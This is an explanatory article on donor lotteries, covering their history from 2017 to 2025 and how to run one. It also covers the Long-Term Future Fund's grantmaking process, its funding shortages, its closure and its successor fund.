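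A third commenter warned that the cost of risk would be about four times as high for a $200,000 block as for a $100,000 one, because doubling the stakes quadruples the variance. As a compromise, the commenter suggested that organisers who could accept pots of different sizes divide the entries into pots of $75,000 to $150,000. The funder would step in only if the total fell below $75,000. The drawback is that donors would not know their exact odds when they paid.

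### What a winner can fund

The winner recommends which grants the host, the charity that holds the pot, should make. Giving What We Can advised its winners and could introduce them to experienced grantmakers. It published the grants even when the winner was anonymous, but winners didn't have to explain their choices in writing. In 2017, one potential entrant said the lottery would be less attractive if winners felt they had to account for their choices, and Deere softened his description of what the organisers expected. Another reader would have preferred at least a short explanation, perhaps published anonymously.

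The host had the final say because an entry was legally a donation to the host. Giving What We Can expected it could fund most registered charities in several countries, and if it rejected a winner's recommendation, the winner could suggest another. In 2020 the organisers, Deere and Vollmer, told readers that no winner had yet had a grant refused. People with unusual plans generally asked in advance, and one organiser could remember firm refusals only for partisan political organisations. The organiser guessed that the charity also couldn't pay for political lobbying, religious missions to save souls, or gifts to individuals with no clear public benefit. For a donor concerned about AI, this would probably rule out a campaign to pass a particular law, but not research into what the law should require.

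Winners could recommend a grant to their own employer, because the organisers had no rule against this for the lottery or for ordinary donations through their website. The organisers looked more closely at grants to individuals and most likely would not have let winners fund themselves.

In *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery*, Deere (2019) warned that the host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, was likely to be somewhat averse to riskier grants, and offered American and British winners who wanted more flexibility their own donor-advised funds. A year later, he and Vollmer still offered these funds but expected most providers to be more restrictive than the Centre. A winner who uses a fund at another charity must follow that charity's rules instead, so she would do well to ask both about an unusual project before choosing.

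### From the first draw to the last

Shulman and Christiano held the first draw on 15 January 2017. Christiano had promised a $100,000 pot and planned to charge a 1% fee, but the 18 entrants contributed only $45,650. On those terms, there was a 54% chance that none of them would win. Christiano reduced the pot to $45,650 in *Donor lottery details*, published a few days before the draw. He also enlarged everyone's share of the numbers to cover the whole range, so that one of the 18 was certain to win. He no longer had any money at risk, so he dropped the fee. The winner could still make a double-or-nothing bet to try for $100,000.

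The new terms may well have changed who won. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had given $5,050, won with a number about 5.065% of the way along the range, but under the original terms his numbers would have ended at 5.05%. If the tickets had stayed in the same order, the next person on the list, Gregory Lewis, would have won and directed $99,000.

Many of the first entrants knew Christiano or each other. A reader called Mac liked the idea but knew none of them and did not think investigating their reputations was worth the time. Mac asked for a registered charity to hold a lottery every year. Later in 2017, Shulman and Christiano asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to take over, and Christiano guaranteed the $100,000 pot. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* lists the draws from 2018 onward.

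| Draw | Organiser | Block sizes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Christiano and Shulman | $45,650 |
| January 2018 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $100,000 |
| January 2019 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2020 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2021 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2022 | Giving What We Can | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
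| January 2023 | Giving What We Can | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| January 2024 | Giving What We Can | $100,000 |
| January 2025 | Giving What We Can | $200,000 |

The backstop funder won for the first time in January 2019, when no entrant held the winning number for the $100,000 block. The organisers reported this as "no winners", which confused several readers. Deere explained that the organisers had set the money aside to help pay winners of future lotteries, and that the guarantor would cover anything beyond that. By then Shulman was the guarantor, using money that the Centre for Effective Altruism held for him to direct.

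The $2 million blocks attracted few donors. In January 2023, the backstop funder won all three draws. Kuhn and Baka's announcement lists the funder's chance of winning each draw, from 74% for the smallest block to 96.6% for the largest. The draws used separate random numbers, so the funder's chance of winning all three was between 53% and 69%. The 96.6% chance means that donors had put only about $68,000 into the $2 million lottery.

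Before those draws, a commenter called Jason objected that anyone who won such a pot would mostly be spending the benefactor's money. He thought potential entrants should ask whether they would choose better than the benefactor. Buonanno replied that the benefactor loses nothing on average, and that a winner who trusts the benefactor's judgement can ask Giving What We Can to let the benefactor choose the grants. This answers the entrant's worry, for the same reason that she can ignore the other entrants' plans. The organiser has a harder problem, because someone had to risk more than $1.9 million for donors to put in $68,000.

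That benefactor did not return the following year. Giving What We Can kept the reasons private but said they were unrelated to the lottery. It appealed for new backstop funders and offered only a $100,000 block for the January 2024 draw. A year later, it was still looking for more funders and said it would probably offer larger pots if it found enough money.

The last draw had a $200,000 block. Its 21 donors contributed $108,577.65, so there was a 54% chance that one of them would win. An anonymous donor won, so the backstop funder had to provide the remaining $91,422.35.

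In April 2025, Giving What We Can announced that it would stop running the lottery and nine other projects. Its leaders thought they had spread their staff and money too thinly, and they wanted to concentrate on the organisation's giving pledge, with the goal of a million people together giving $3 billion a year. They also did not think they were the best people to run a lottery, though they did not claim that the lottery had failed. They promised to keep helping past winners who had not yet spent their pots.

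The announcement listed 16 lotteries since 2018, with total winnings of $4.7 million. Eight of them took place before Giving What We Can took over at the end of 2021, and the count excludes the first draw in 2017. The 16 listed blocks add up to $7.42 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from the four blocks, worth $2.7 million, that the backstop funder won in 2019 and 2023.

Giving What We Can held early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about taking on the lottery, but neither appears to have done so. In December 2025, Buonanno wrote in the comments on Baka and colleagues' announcement that Giving What We Can would not run a lottery that year, and that people could organise their own if there was enough interest. No other organisation seems to have held a public donor lottery since January 2025, though a private one between friends would be hard to find. *Announcing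 the 2025 Effective Altruism Donor Lottery* (Griffes, 2025), in which the winner would also choose a thinker to honour with a marble bust, was published on 1 April and appears to have been an April Fools' joke.

### Running a lottery without an organisation

Friends can hold a lottery with very little equipment. A commenter on *Donor lottery details* set one up in a single sentence, promising Michael Nielsen $60,000 to donate as he pleases if the beacon's string at noon on 2 April 2017 fell in a certain range. The range covers 1% of the possible values, so a fair price for that chance would be $600. Christiano spent three or four hours in total organising and thinking about the first lottery, and expected later ones to take less time.

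The simplest version has no backstop funder. If five friends each plan to give $2,000, they can draw one name and let that person choose where all $10,000 goes. For a pot larger than their combined donations, they need someone with more money who is willing to hold the unsold numbers. Shulman suggests a friend who already gives to a charity with a very large budget. Losing one year's donation would make little difference to that charity, so the friend has little reason to charge a fee. For gifts as small as $10 or $100, Shulman recommends a draw between two friends first, with the winner taking the combined sum into a larger lottery.

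The participants should agree in writing on the size of the pot, the range of numbers each holds, and the exact minute of the draw. They should also decide who gets any investment returns earned while the winner is deciding where to give the money. To prevent later arguments, Christiano calculated a hash of his terms and planned to post it on Twitter before the draw. Anyone who kept a copy of the hash could tell whether he had changed the wording.

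Someone also has to hold the money. Christiano used a donor-advised fund at Vanguard Charitable, which had a minimum contribution of $5,000. To include smaller donors, he let them swap donations with him. A participant could give $500 to a charity Christiano already planned to support, and Christiano would give that charity $500 less and use the money for the lottery. The swap also spared participants the trouble of paying into his account.

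These arrangements rely on trust, because there is no binding contract. Friends who keep their money until after the draw also risk a loser refusing to pay. Paying into a shared account first avoids that problem, provided everyone trusts the person who controls it.

A public lottery is harder to run. Giving What We Can offered to share its source code with a new host and advise it during the handover, but the host would have to set up its own legal and financial framework. It would also need a backstop funder, which Giving What We Can had struggled to find for larger pots.

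### Other ways to choose who decides

In 2021, Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher, questioned whether people who give more should have a better chance of directing the pot. He values randomness partly because a person chosen by chance may look beyond the charities that established grantmakers already know. The draw can also let someone no foundation would have hired prove that they are good at grantmaking. He argues that weighting the draw by donation reduces both benefits because it favours rich donors, whose views already influence charity a lot.

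One of his alternatives gives every donor an equal chance of winning. Suppose nine people give $1,000 each and a tenth gives $91,000. In an ordinary lottery, the tenth donor directs $91,000 on average, the amount she gave. With equal chances, each of the ten directs $10,000 on average. The nine small donors gain a lot, but the large donor loses control of most of her gift and has a strong reason to stay out, which would reduce the pot to $9,000.

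Equal chances would let someone pay $1 for a chance to direct the whole pot, so Belfield suggested a minimum contribution, such as $500. Nobody would then have a reason to contribute more than the minimum, since a $5,000 gift would buy the same chance. He also considered giving better odds to smaller donors, underrepresented groups, or people in particular places, such as the Global South. Each of these would widen the range of people who decide, but giving directly would be better for donors who got worse odds than their gifts normally buy, unless the benefits of pooling made up for the difference.

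A voting pool would let donors elect one of themselves or an outsider to decide where the money goes. They could choose someone with relevant experience, but a minority might lose every year. If 40% of the money comes from donors who want to prevent pandemics and 60% from donors concerned about AI, an ordinary lottery gives the pandemic group the pot in two years out of five on average, while a majority vote might never give it to them.

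The EA Forum, an online discussion site, holds a yearly donation election that resembles a voting pool, except that people vote for charities directly. *Donation election 2025* describes a shared fund, ranked-choice voting, and a rule that only people who already had accounts could take part. According to *Donation election 2025 winners* (2025), 314 people voted but only 44 donated, so at least 270 voters had no money in the pool. The three winners shared about $15,200. Two work on animal welfare and the third on malaria, so the fund gave nothing to AI safety, even if some donors had hoped it would.

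People who disagreed with Belfield replied that entrants join a lottery to improve their own giving, and that a winner owes the others nothing. Belfield said he would feel responsible for money that a group had pooled. If the aim is to govern shared money fairly, equal chances or a vote might be reasonable. But a donor who gives $1,000 and wants to direct $1,000 on average needs odds proportional to her gift.

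Cause-specific pools can keep those odds. Donors could enter a lottery whose winner may fund only existential risk reduction, so they wouldn't have to worry about the pot going to an unrelated cause. The restriction also reduces the risk that one cause loses all its funding in an unlucky year. However, the winner can't switch to another cause if her research changes her mind, and each pool would need enough entrants or its own backstop funder. Belfield probably preferred a cause-specific pool with a minimum gift and equal chances for everyone who met it.

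## The case for expert-run funds and how the Long-Term Future Fund chose its grants

A lottery winner has to look for projects to fund, whereas the managers of an expert-run fund receive requests from hundreds of people. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and now runs its successor, argues that most individual donors will achieve more by giving to a fund than by choosing recipients themselves.

### What a fund can do that a small donor can't

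A donor who spends a few evenings looking for places to give will find organisations with communications staff and established networks. She probably won't hear about a physicist who needs four months' living costs to try AI safety research. EA Funds concludes that donors without good sources tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is often what needs more money least. If so, even a donor with excellent judgement would do badly, because she would never hear about the best options.

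A fund manager also has more proposals to compare. Someone who has read fifty requests for a year of independent research can tell whether the fifty-first is unusually good. Managers who see many similar projects can warn a new grantee about what usually goes wrong, and they can ask other funders what they plan to support. The LTFF's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) describes a grant to a researcher whose work concerned both effective altruism and the long-term future. The LTFF split the cost with another fund that was a better fit for the effective altruism part.

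Every grant also takes staff time, because somebody has to check that it is legal, send the money and collect a report. If that time costs $500 for a grant to a researcher abroad, it would use up half of a $1,000 gift but little more than 1% of a $43,000 grant. Donors usually can't deduct gifts to individuals from their taxes, but the Centre for Effective Altruism had built a system that let them deduct gifts to the LTFF even when the money went on to an individual.

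EA Funds adds that early-stage grants mostly return little or nothing, and that a few large successes make up for the rest. If 2% of grants are large successes, a donor who makes one grant has a 2% chance of funding one, while a fund that makes 263 grants has a 99.5% chance of funding at least one. But pooling alone doesn't raise the average result per grant. A donor who cares only about how much good to expect from a donation benefits from the fund only if its managers choose better grants or spend less on choosing each one.

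EA Funds was asking for donations when it made this case, and it conceded that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities than its managers. The *Long-Term Future Fund* page on Manifund, a website for funding projects, made the same concession. It also suggested that donors give elsewhere if they preferred established organisations, doubted the risk from AI, or thought that larger funders would pay for the best projects anyway.

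### The size of the fund and the people it paid

From 2017 to its closure, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, averaging about $43,000 each. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) describes how quickly the fund grew while she was a manager and then its chair. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, roughly a third of all the grants in its history, worth about $9.1 million.

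Most of the money went to people and projects with short track records. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund listed independent researchers and writers, new research projects, young organisations, event organisers and people changing careers among its frequent recipients. All but one of the grants in the November 2020 round went to individuals. When a donor asked why, Oliver Habryka, then a fund manager, said that Coefficient Giving very rarely made grants below about $300,000 and that many private donors avoided individuals (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). He thought that without the fund there would have been a large gap in funding for people starting out.

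Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and fund manager, gave another reason. He estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still training new staff properly, which left many talented people without a position. A grant could support them until an organisation had room. Gleave was more doubtful about people working alone for many years, and wanted to see why no organisation would suit them. Other managers worried more about the incentives inside universities and were more willing to fund independent work.

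The fund supported a narrower range of causes than its name and published aims suggested, so a donor worried mainly about nuclear war would have mostly funded work on other causes. A commenter who classified its grants in late 2020 found that AI had received over half of the money, about 19 times as much as pandemics. Jonas Vollmer, who then headed EA Funds, replied that few people had applied with work on pandemics. Five years later Parikh wrote, in a comment on *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*, that grants outside AI and biosecurity were rare and that biosecurity grants had become relatively rare too.

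### One application, from form to payment

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which the Long-Term Future Fund published in August 2023, describes a hypothetical physics PhD student who wants $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. Her application would have gone through the following steps that year.

Until 2021 the fund held three rounds a year, and an applicant who missed one had to wait for the next. Bergal became chair in February of that year and replaced the rounds with rolling applications, so people could apply on any day. She believes this change brought in good projects that other funders never saw. The application form was short. EA Funds' *Open Positions* gave the usual grant size as $5,000 to $100,000, though a grant could be as low as $1,000 or higher than $300,000.

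The chair then assigned the application to one fund manager, called the principal investigator. The investigator read it closely and might interview the student, look at her earlier work, contact her references or ask an outside expert. For new grantees, managers often set the stipend at roughly 70% of what they expected the person to earn in industry. The investigator wrote a short assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact.

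Managers rarely calculated that score. One guessed that they made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Another usually compared an application with a grant that was only just worth making. If a proposal cost $75,000 and the borderline grant cost $15,000, he asked whether he would rather have the proposal or five more grants like the borderline one.

Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above the funding bar. In April 2019, according to the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), managers had instead combined independent votes with discussion until they agreed. Averaging lets an enthusiastic minority get a project funded. With a bar of 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 are enough, since they average 3. It also lets one strong opponent block a grant, since 3.5, 3.5 and 1 average only 2.7.

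By 2023 this protection was weaker than it sounds. Bergal writes that only one manager looked at most applications in detail, and that she herself gave them a second look. She says the fund's culture had moved from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". The physics student's result would therefore have depended heavily on which manager received her application.

### How the managers set the bar

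The bar for funding depended on how much money the fund had. Managers could rank the applications by average score and add up the costs from the top until they reached the budget. The score of the last project they could afford was roughly the bar. In the 2023 post, Linch Zhang and Parikh used six months of real applications to work out what different budgets would buy, then invented example proposals by blending real ones. Each row of the table shows a project the fund would probably not have paid for with the budget in the row above.

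| Budget for six months | Funding bar | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | A year for a computer science graduate to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Two weeks for a researcher with legal expertise to study antitrust law and AI safety ($2,500) |
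| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year in a new research area for someone whose earlier funded training brought no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel to present a paper that the managers don't think matters much ($2,000) |

The bar was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. Managers scored carefully only near the bar, because they mainly wanted to know whether a project would pass. A score of 4 therefore didn't mean a project would do twice as much good as one scoring 2.

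Zhang also describes a typical borderline applicant. A recent graduate of a leading university asks for a stipend for six to twelve months to explore a question that excites her mentor but not the fund's managers. She has attended some reading groups and is clearly competent but not exceptional. A stronger record or signs of unusual dedication would raise her score, and evidence of deceit or of reckless projects would lower it. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have passed a bar of 2.0 and just missed one of 2.5.

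The managers could have kept the bar steadier by saving money from good years, but they generally smoothed spending only over a few months. They said they weren't experts on when the field should spend its money, that a foundation could invest the savings better, and that donors had complained about funds that left donations unspent. These are fair reasons for a fund whose donors can save for themselves, but the policy was hard on applicants. The fund would have accepted a project with a score of 2.6 in June 2023 and rejected the same project in August.

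### Managers who knew the applicants

The people who know a small field well also know each other, so expert grantmakers can have conflicts of interest. In February 2020 Habryka published the Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy on such conflicts, *Request for Feedback*. Under the draft, a fund manager could not vote on an application from a close relative or from someone who had been their romantic partner in the past year. A manager who shared a house with an applicant could vote, but the fund would publish the connection if it made the grant. The same rule applied to some older romances and to applicants who employed a manager's close friend. Managers would not have to disclose ordinary friendships with applicants.

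Several readers found this too lax. One wanted managers to withdraw from decisions about close friends and active collaborators, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Another pointed out that a manager who couldn't vote could still share what they knew with the others, who would then have to investigate the grant themselves.

Habryka answered that they had no time to do so. One person investigated most grants, usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and the whole team could spend at most an hour together on each. If the manager who knew the applicant withdrew, the others would either reject the grant or vote based only on how much they trusted that manager. He preferred to publish the conflict and gather more references.

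His answer explains why withdrawal would have meant losing good grants. It also means that, for some grants, the only person who could judge the applicant was a friend. In the 2020 question session, Vollmer recalled one case where the fund may not have handled a conflict well, and said its practices had since improved.

### From approval to payment

When an application scored above the bar, the fund formally recommended the grant to the charity that held the money, and the charity's staff still had to check it. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a sister fund that scored applications in the same way, sent approved grants to reviewers who knew the details of charity law. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* reports that almost all of these grants passed.

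That figure leaves out projects that managers never put forward. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh writes that many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, companies or work close to policy, and that these took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over the years, he noticed that he was changing which projects he would consider to suit the charity. The charity that holds a fund's money limits what its experts can do with it, even though, as supporters say, a fund spreads legal costs over many grants.

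Managers sometimes asked an applicant's permission to recommend the project to a private donor instead, either because the charity could not easily make the grant or because the project needed more explanation than a short public report could give. Grantees had to report how they had spent their money. Managers assessed a grantee's work in detail if the grantee applied again, but the fund made too many small grants to evaluate every one.

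### What the managers wrote about their reasons

In the Long-Term Future Fund's early years, donors could read why a manager had supported each grant. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) covers 13 grants worth $415,697, and with a few exceptions, the manager most enthusiastic about a grant wrote the explanation.

Stag Lynn received $23,000 to spend a year improving his technical skills so that he could contribute to AI safety. He had no fixed project. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended him, argued that Lynn was clever, productive and altruistic, and would contribute more this way than by finishing his degree. Lynn was living with Zhu at the time and doing odd jobs for him. Zhu disclosed this and added an assessment by Habryka, who cited Lynn's success in mathematics competitions and called such success one of the best predictors of progress on the central problems of AI safety.

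Habryka's note lets readers question whether competition results predict success in research. It is less useful as an independent check because Habryka also knew Lynn. Zhu disclosed a personal connection in three of his four grants that round.

A second of these was $10,000 for Roam Research, which was developing a note-taking application. Zhu had at first doubted that Roam would ever have active users. He changed his mind after a year of occasional conversations with its chief executive, a friend and former housemate, and after seeing recent progress on the product. The grant might help indirectly, by letting researchers organise their thoughts better and so do more useful work. Zhu cited one researcher at a safety institute who claimed that the note-taking method behind Roam had doubled his productivity.

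Habryka recommended $36,982 for Sören Mindermann, a doctoral student at Oxford who wanted to roughly double his stipend of £15,000 a year. Mindermann said he was losing time and energy by economising on taxis, meals, housing and health care. Habryka had a good impression of him but wrote that he was "not currently very excited" about the work of the team led by Mindermann's co-supervisor. He supported the grant because he trusted Bostrom and other researchers at the same institute, and because he thought low pay forced many people in the field into bad compromises.

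Habryka had doubts about nearly everything he funded. He could usually imagine a better project than the one proposed, and often chose an applicant because nobody else had applied to do that kind of work, as with a $20,000 grant for fiction about existential risk. He guessed that the August round was about 25% less cost-effective than the previous one, though still much better than what donors would otherwise do with the money.

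Because so much of this reasoning rested on years of acquaintance, a donor could hardly have reproduced it in a few evenings, and she couldn't easily check it. But the reports let her see what kind of judgement she was relying on, so she could stop giving if she thought, for example, that a housemate's recommendation was worthless.

Public explanations may also have made the managers more cautious. In the 2020 question session, a donor said he disagreed with only one of the grants in that year's last three reports. This worried him because, if the managers knew much more than donors did, some of their best grants should have looked strange to him. One manager agreed that the fund had been under pressure to make safer grants and thought this had reduced its expected value by a lot. Another replied that grants donors can understand also have advantages, because they attract more donations and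 let donors hold the managers to account.

The fund stopped writing long reports after the one covering 2021. Bergal ended the requirement because managers were overwhelmed with applications, and the fund listed its grants in a database instead. She also let grantees ask for privacy, and 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants that it didn't report publicly. A few of these concerned dangerous information, but more often the grantee didn't want a public link to the effective altruism community. Bergal thought it was worth giving up some shared knowledge to make more good grants.

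The fund published a new report in August 2023, and readers again used it to question the managers. One asked how a grant to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, would reduce existential risk. A commenter from outside the fund replied that it could be dangerous either to give influence to systems that only seemed conscious or to mistreat enormous numbers of systems that were.

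### Slow replies and the shortage of 2023

Half of applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 waited more than 29 days for an answer. According to Bergal, the mean wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which suggests that a minority waited much longer. In late 2023 the EA Funds website still said that grants were "usually granted within 21 days". One person who had applied at the end of April 2023 wrote that summer that two emails had gone unanswered. A member of the team apologised and said the fund had missed them.

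Bergal accepts a fair share of the blame. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund alongside their main jobs, and EA Funds had a single full-time employee. Under the old system, a manager could set aside a busy fortnight for each round, but rolling applications meant a separate deadline for each applicant. The number of applications also rose, from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Part of the rise followed the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed a large rival funder. When Bergal hired managers she considered weaker, she had to check more of their work, which further slowed the step that was already slowest.

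In 2023 the fund ran short of money. It was spending about $1 million a month in the spring and had $992,871 left on 3 July, enough for roughly one month. It was also trying to rely less on Coefficient Giving, which had supplied about 45% of its funding in 2022. Coefficient Giving agreed to add $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million, but those donors had to give first. Meanwhile, the managers paused about 40% of the grants that had passed the bar, starting with the lowest-scoring ones.

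At least some applicants didn't know about the hold. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, ran out of money while it waited for the LTFF to decide. Its leader had recently spoken to a donor who could have paid for another year, but the donor hesitated because the LTFF hadn't decided. The donor assumed that the fund's managers had money but also had some private concern about the organisation. Its leader learned that the LTFF was short of funds only after AI Safety Support had announced that it was out of money.

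This is one side's account. Its author was also burnt out and didn't want to still be in charge when the organisation next needed money, so an earlier decision might not have kept it open for long. But the case shows that when other donors treat the experts' decision as evidence, a delay can make a good project look bad, a risk that arguments for expert funds tend to leave out. One email explaining the shortage would have let the applicant correct the donor's mistake.

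Bergal changed the application form to warn that the fund might miss deadlines and to encourage urgent applicants to try other funders too. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund went back to application rounds as a trial. People who applied by 15 February would hear by 31 March, and most would have their money by the end of April. Urgent applicants could use a faster route with a substantially higher bar for funding. The managers hoped that rounds would make the waiting time predictable and let them set the bar for a whole group of applications at once. The new team at EA Funds has returned to rolling applications, now with full-time staff.

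### Whether a fund misses people who don't apply

Supporters of donor lotteries argue that a winner can give to almost anyone, while a fund chooses only among its applicants. Habryka described this limit in 2019. He said he had many ideas for projects he would rather have funded, but the fund was set up to select from applicants, and he had little time to get new projects started.

The managers replied that the formal difference is small. They could invite anyone to apply, and in one round they made several grants to people they had approached directly. After Bergal's changes, EA Funds also let the public suggest other people for grants, though it expected to follow up on only a few suggestions. A lottery winner's chosen recipient also has to fill in forms for the charity. One manager added that the LTFF's form took so little effort that a person who ignored it even after an invitation was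 probably not a promising grantee.

They admitted that the applicant pool limited them in practice. They wanted to publish lists of projects they hoped to fund and to approach more people directly, but evaluating existing applications took up their time. On one rough estimate, the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. With 878 applications, that comes to about three hours per application, or 30 hours for every $100,000 granted. The winner in the earlier invented example spends about 149 hours on the same amount. She starts with less knowledge and needs many of those hours to catch up, but she can spend some of them looking for people who would never apply.

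A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, said that managers with little time relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so they were much more likely to fund people they already knew of. More applications would not have solved this problem. Managers found it easy to fund members of the effective altruism community and often missed promising outsiders. New organisations with large budgets or unfamiliar plans also did badly, because they took the longest to evaluate. The recipient of a 2019 policy grant complained that the fund invited applications for work on public policy but hardly ever seemed to fund new projects of that kind.

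A lottery winner might have the same habits. If she belongs to the same community and asks the same experts for advice, she will hear many of the same names. One supporter of the fund thought individual donors would choose better than the managers only if they knew of specific opportunities the managers had missed, or had a very different view of the world. A biologist with ten years' experience in public health laboratories could meet both conditions and would have good reason to choose for herself, but a programmer who reads the same websites as the fund managers probably wouldn't.

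## How an expert fund should be organised

The LTFF's managers had other jobs, so applicants waited longer for answers. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund when it closed, still thinks the best judges of a project are people who spend most of their time doing similar work. But EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with a fund run by full-time staff.

### Why the managers closed the LTFF

Parikh writes that few other funders made grants for AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017. By 2026, several had programmes that made many grants for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building (recruiting and training people for a field). Applicants the LTFF turned down could then apply elsewhere.

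Supporters of the fund had not always expected this. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* welcomed newer funders of career development but doubted that anyone would soon replace everything the LTFF did, because proposed alternatives often ended quickly or turned out narrower than planned. It listed examples of what the fund supported, including independent voices on AI safety and new specialisms such as information security aimed at existential risk. Parikh's list of rivals doesn't fully answer that doubt, because four programmes could each do one part of the job well and still leave a researcher whose project fits none of them without funding.

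Parikh and his colleagues also had other work that felt more valuable to them than choosing grants. Oliver Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose grants together.

The third reason was legal friction, which had led Parikh to adjust which grants he would consider to suit the Centre for Effective Altruism's needs. He thinks the Centre's caution is reasonable and says his objection is a matter of preference that doesn't carry over to the new fund. The new fund can still consider grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, and he understands that EA Funds is working on easier ways to make them. But the new team works inside the same charity and under the same law, so a donor who hopes to support such projects shouldn't assume that the difficulty ended when Parikh left.

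Parikh opposed EA Funds giving its new team the LTFF's name because he thinks the LTFF's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. With that name, the new team would have started with a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned. A different name means donors have to assess the new fund afresh, and its head, Lowe Lundin, can build his own record.

That left about $3.7 million. The old managers kept about $2.8 million to distribute themselves and gave about $0.9 million to the new fund. Parikh says this split let them finish without lowering their standards much to use up the money. Most of their share was to go through Lightcone Commons, where Habryka listed the LTFF for about $2 million. That would leave around $0.8 million for people who had already applied to the LTFF.

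The gift to the new fund is somewhat at odds with the reason for retiring the name, because if donors had trusted particular people, they had not chosen Lundin. Parikh answers that he wanted to preserve a well-known place where people with early-stage projects can apply at any time without an introduction, and a fund with no money would have had to raise some before promising any grants. Donors who gave to the LTFF because they admired its managers might have wanted those managers to spend all the money, while donors who mainly wanted such a place to exist might have given the successor more than a quarter.

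### Whether grantmaking should be a full-time job

Parikh accepts that small grants need someone's steady attention, especially at a charity where grantmakers have to coordinate with operations staff. But he argues that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund. They spend little time building organisations or doing technical research, and few have enough years of experience in any one area to understand it deeply.

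Suppose a researcher spends six months testing a popular method for catching AI systems that lie, and finds that it fails. If she later reads an application that relies on the method, she knows what is wrong with it. A full-time grantmaker has to ask others, and many of the people he hears from are applicants, who may be using the method themselves. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers are also slow to change direction, because they have to look for bad news that a researcher can't avoid and because they have past commitments to the community. If a grantmaker has paid ten groups to develop the method, changing direction would mean an awkward conversation with each of them.

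Deep knowledge also gives evaluators the confidence to back good ideas that most people overlook or look down on. Parikh therefore doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending much more money well. He would rather improve the field's ability to notice underrated considerations and act on them decisively.

One argument for a full-time team is that it can decide on applications faster. EA Funds argues that the number of people who try to start an organisation depends partly on how difficult the attempt is, and for most of them it means months of uncertain fundraising when they could have a safe job. Someone who has to accept or refuse a place on a doctoral programme within days can't use an expert judgement that arrives three months later. Full-time staff can also keep track of what earlier grantees achieved, which the LTFF's managers mostly did only when a grantee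 applied again.

EA Funds believes its Animal Welfare Fund did well mainly because Karolina Sarek took it on full-time and hired a strong team. The success it describes is an ambitious strategy and a lot of money raised, so this example is better evidence about how to run and finance a fund than about how to choose grants.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives evidence for both sides. He has evaluated applications as a "recommender" in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he reports that recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round. The latest round had over 200 applications, which leaves nine minutes for each. He consistently spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt "starved for time" and thought the process was breaking down. In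 July he planned to publish a third edition of his yearly guide to non-profits, but he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that by December he had not had time to update it.

He says people trust him to direct large sums because he spends his days trying to understand things and explaining them to others. He says he has to protect this work to stay useful as a judge, so he doesn't conclude that he should evaluate charities full-time. He blames part of the time shortage on the procedure, which made every recommender deal with every application several times. On Lightcone Commons he planned to skip applications outside his main interests, so part-time judges may get much more done in the same hours if each sticks to what they know.

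Parikh's concession favours a full-time team for most of what the LTFF did. A student who wants a few thousand dollars to change careers needs a prompt, competent answer, and a brilliant judge can add little to that. His argument is stronger for a new organisation built on an unfashionable idea, which a competent evaluator might reject even with plenty of time. A full-time grantmaker can call a researcher for advice more easily than a researcher can find another 20 hours a week to evaluate grants. But the grantmaker has to know whom to call and when to distrust the answer, and Parikh would say that people learn this by doing the work.

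### The Transformative AI Fund

Lundin ran his own consultancy and co-founded Impact Academy (now SteadRise), so he doesn't quite fit Parikh's picture of a grantmaker who has never built anything. He also led the AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation. When the fund opened, EA Funds was hiring a second full-time grantmaker, who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. Parikh had also agreed to advise.

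EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives the typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000. Grants rarely exceed $300,000, and the team doesn't expect to make grants over about $1 million for the foreseeable future. The fund supports individuals, new organisations and established ones that are trying something new, and leaves their later growth to larger funders. Those funders often find a $25,000 request too small to evaluate, but a first grant of that size can decide whether a pilot project happens.

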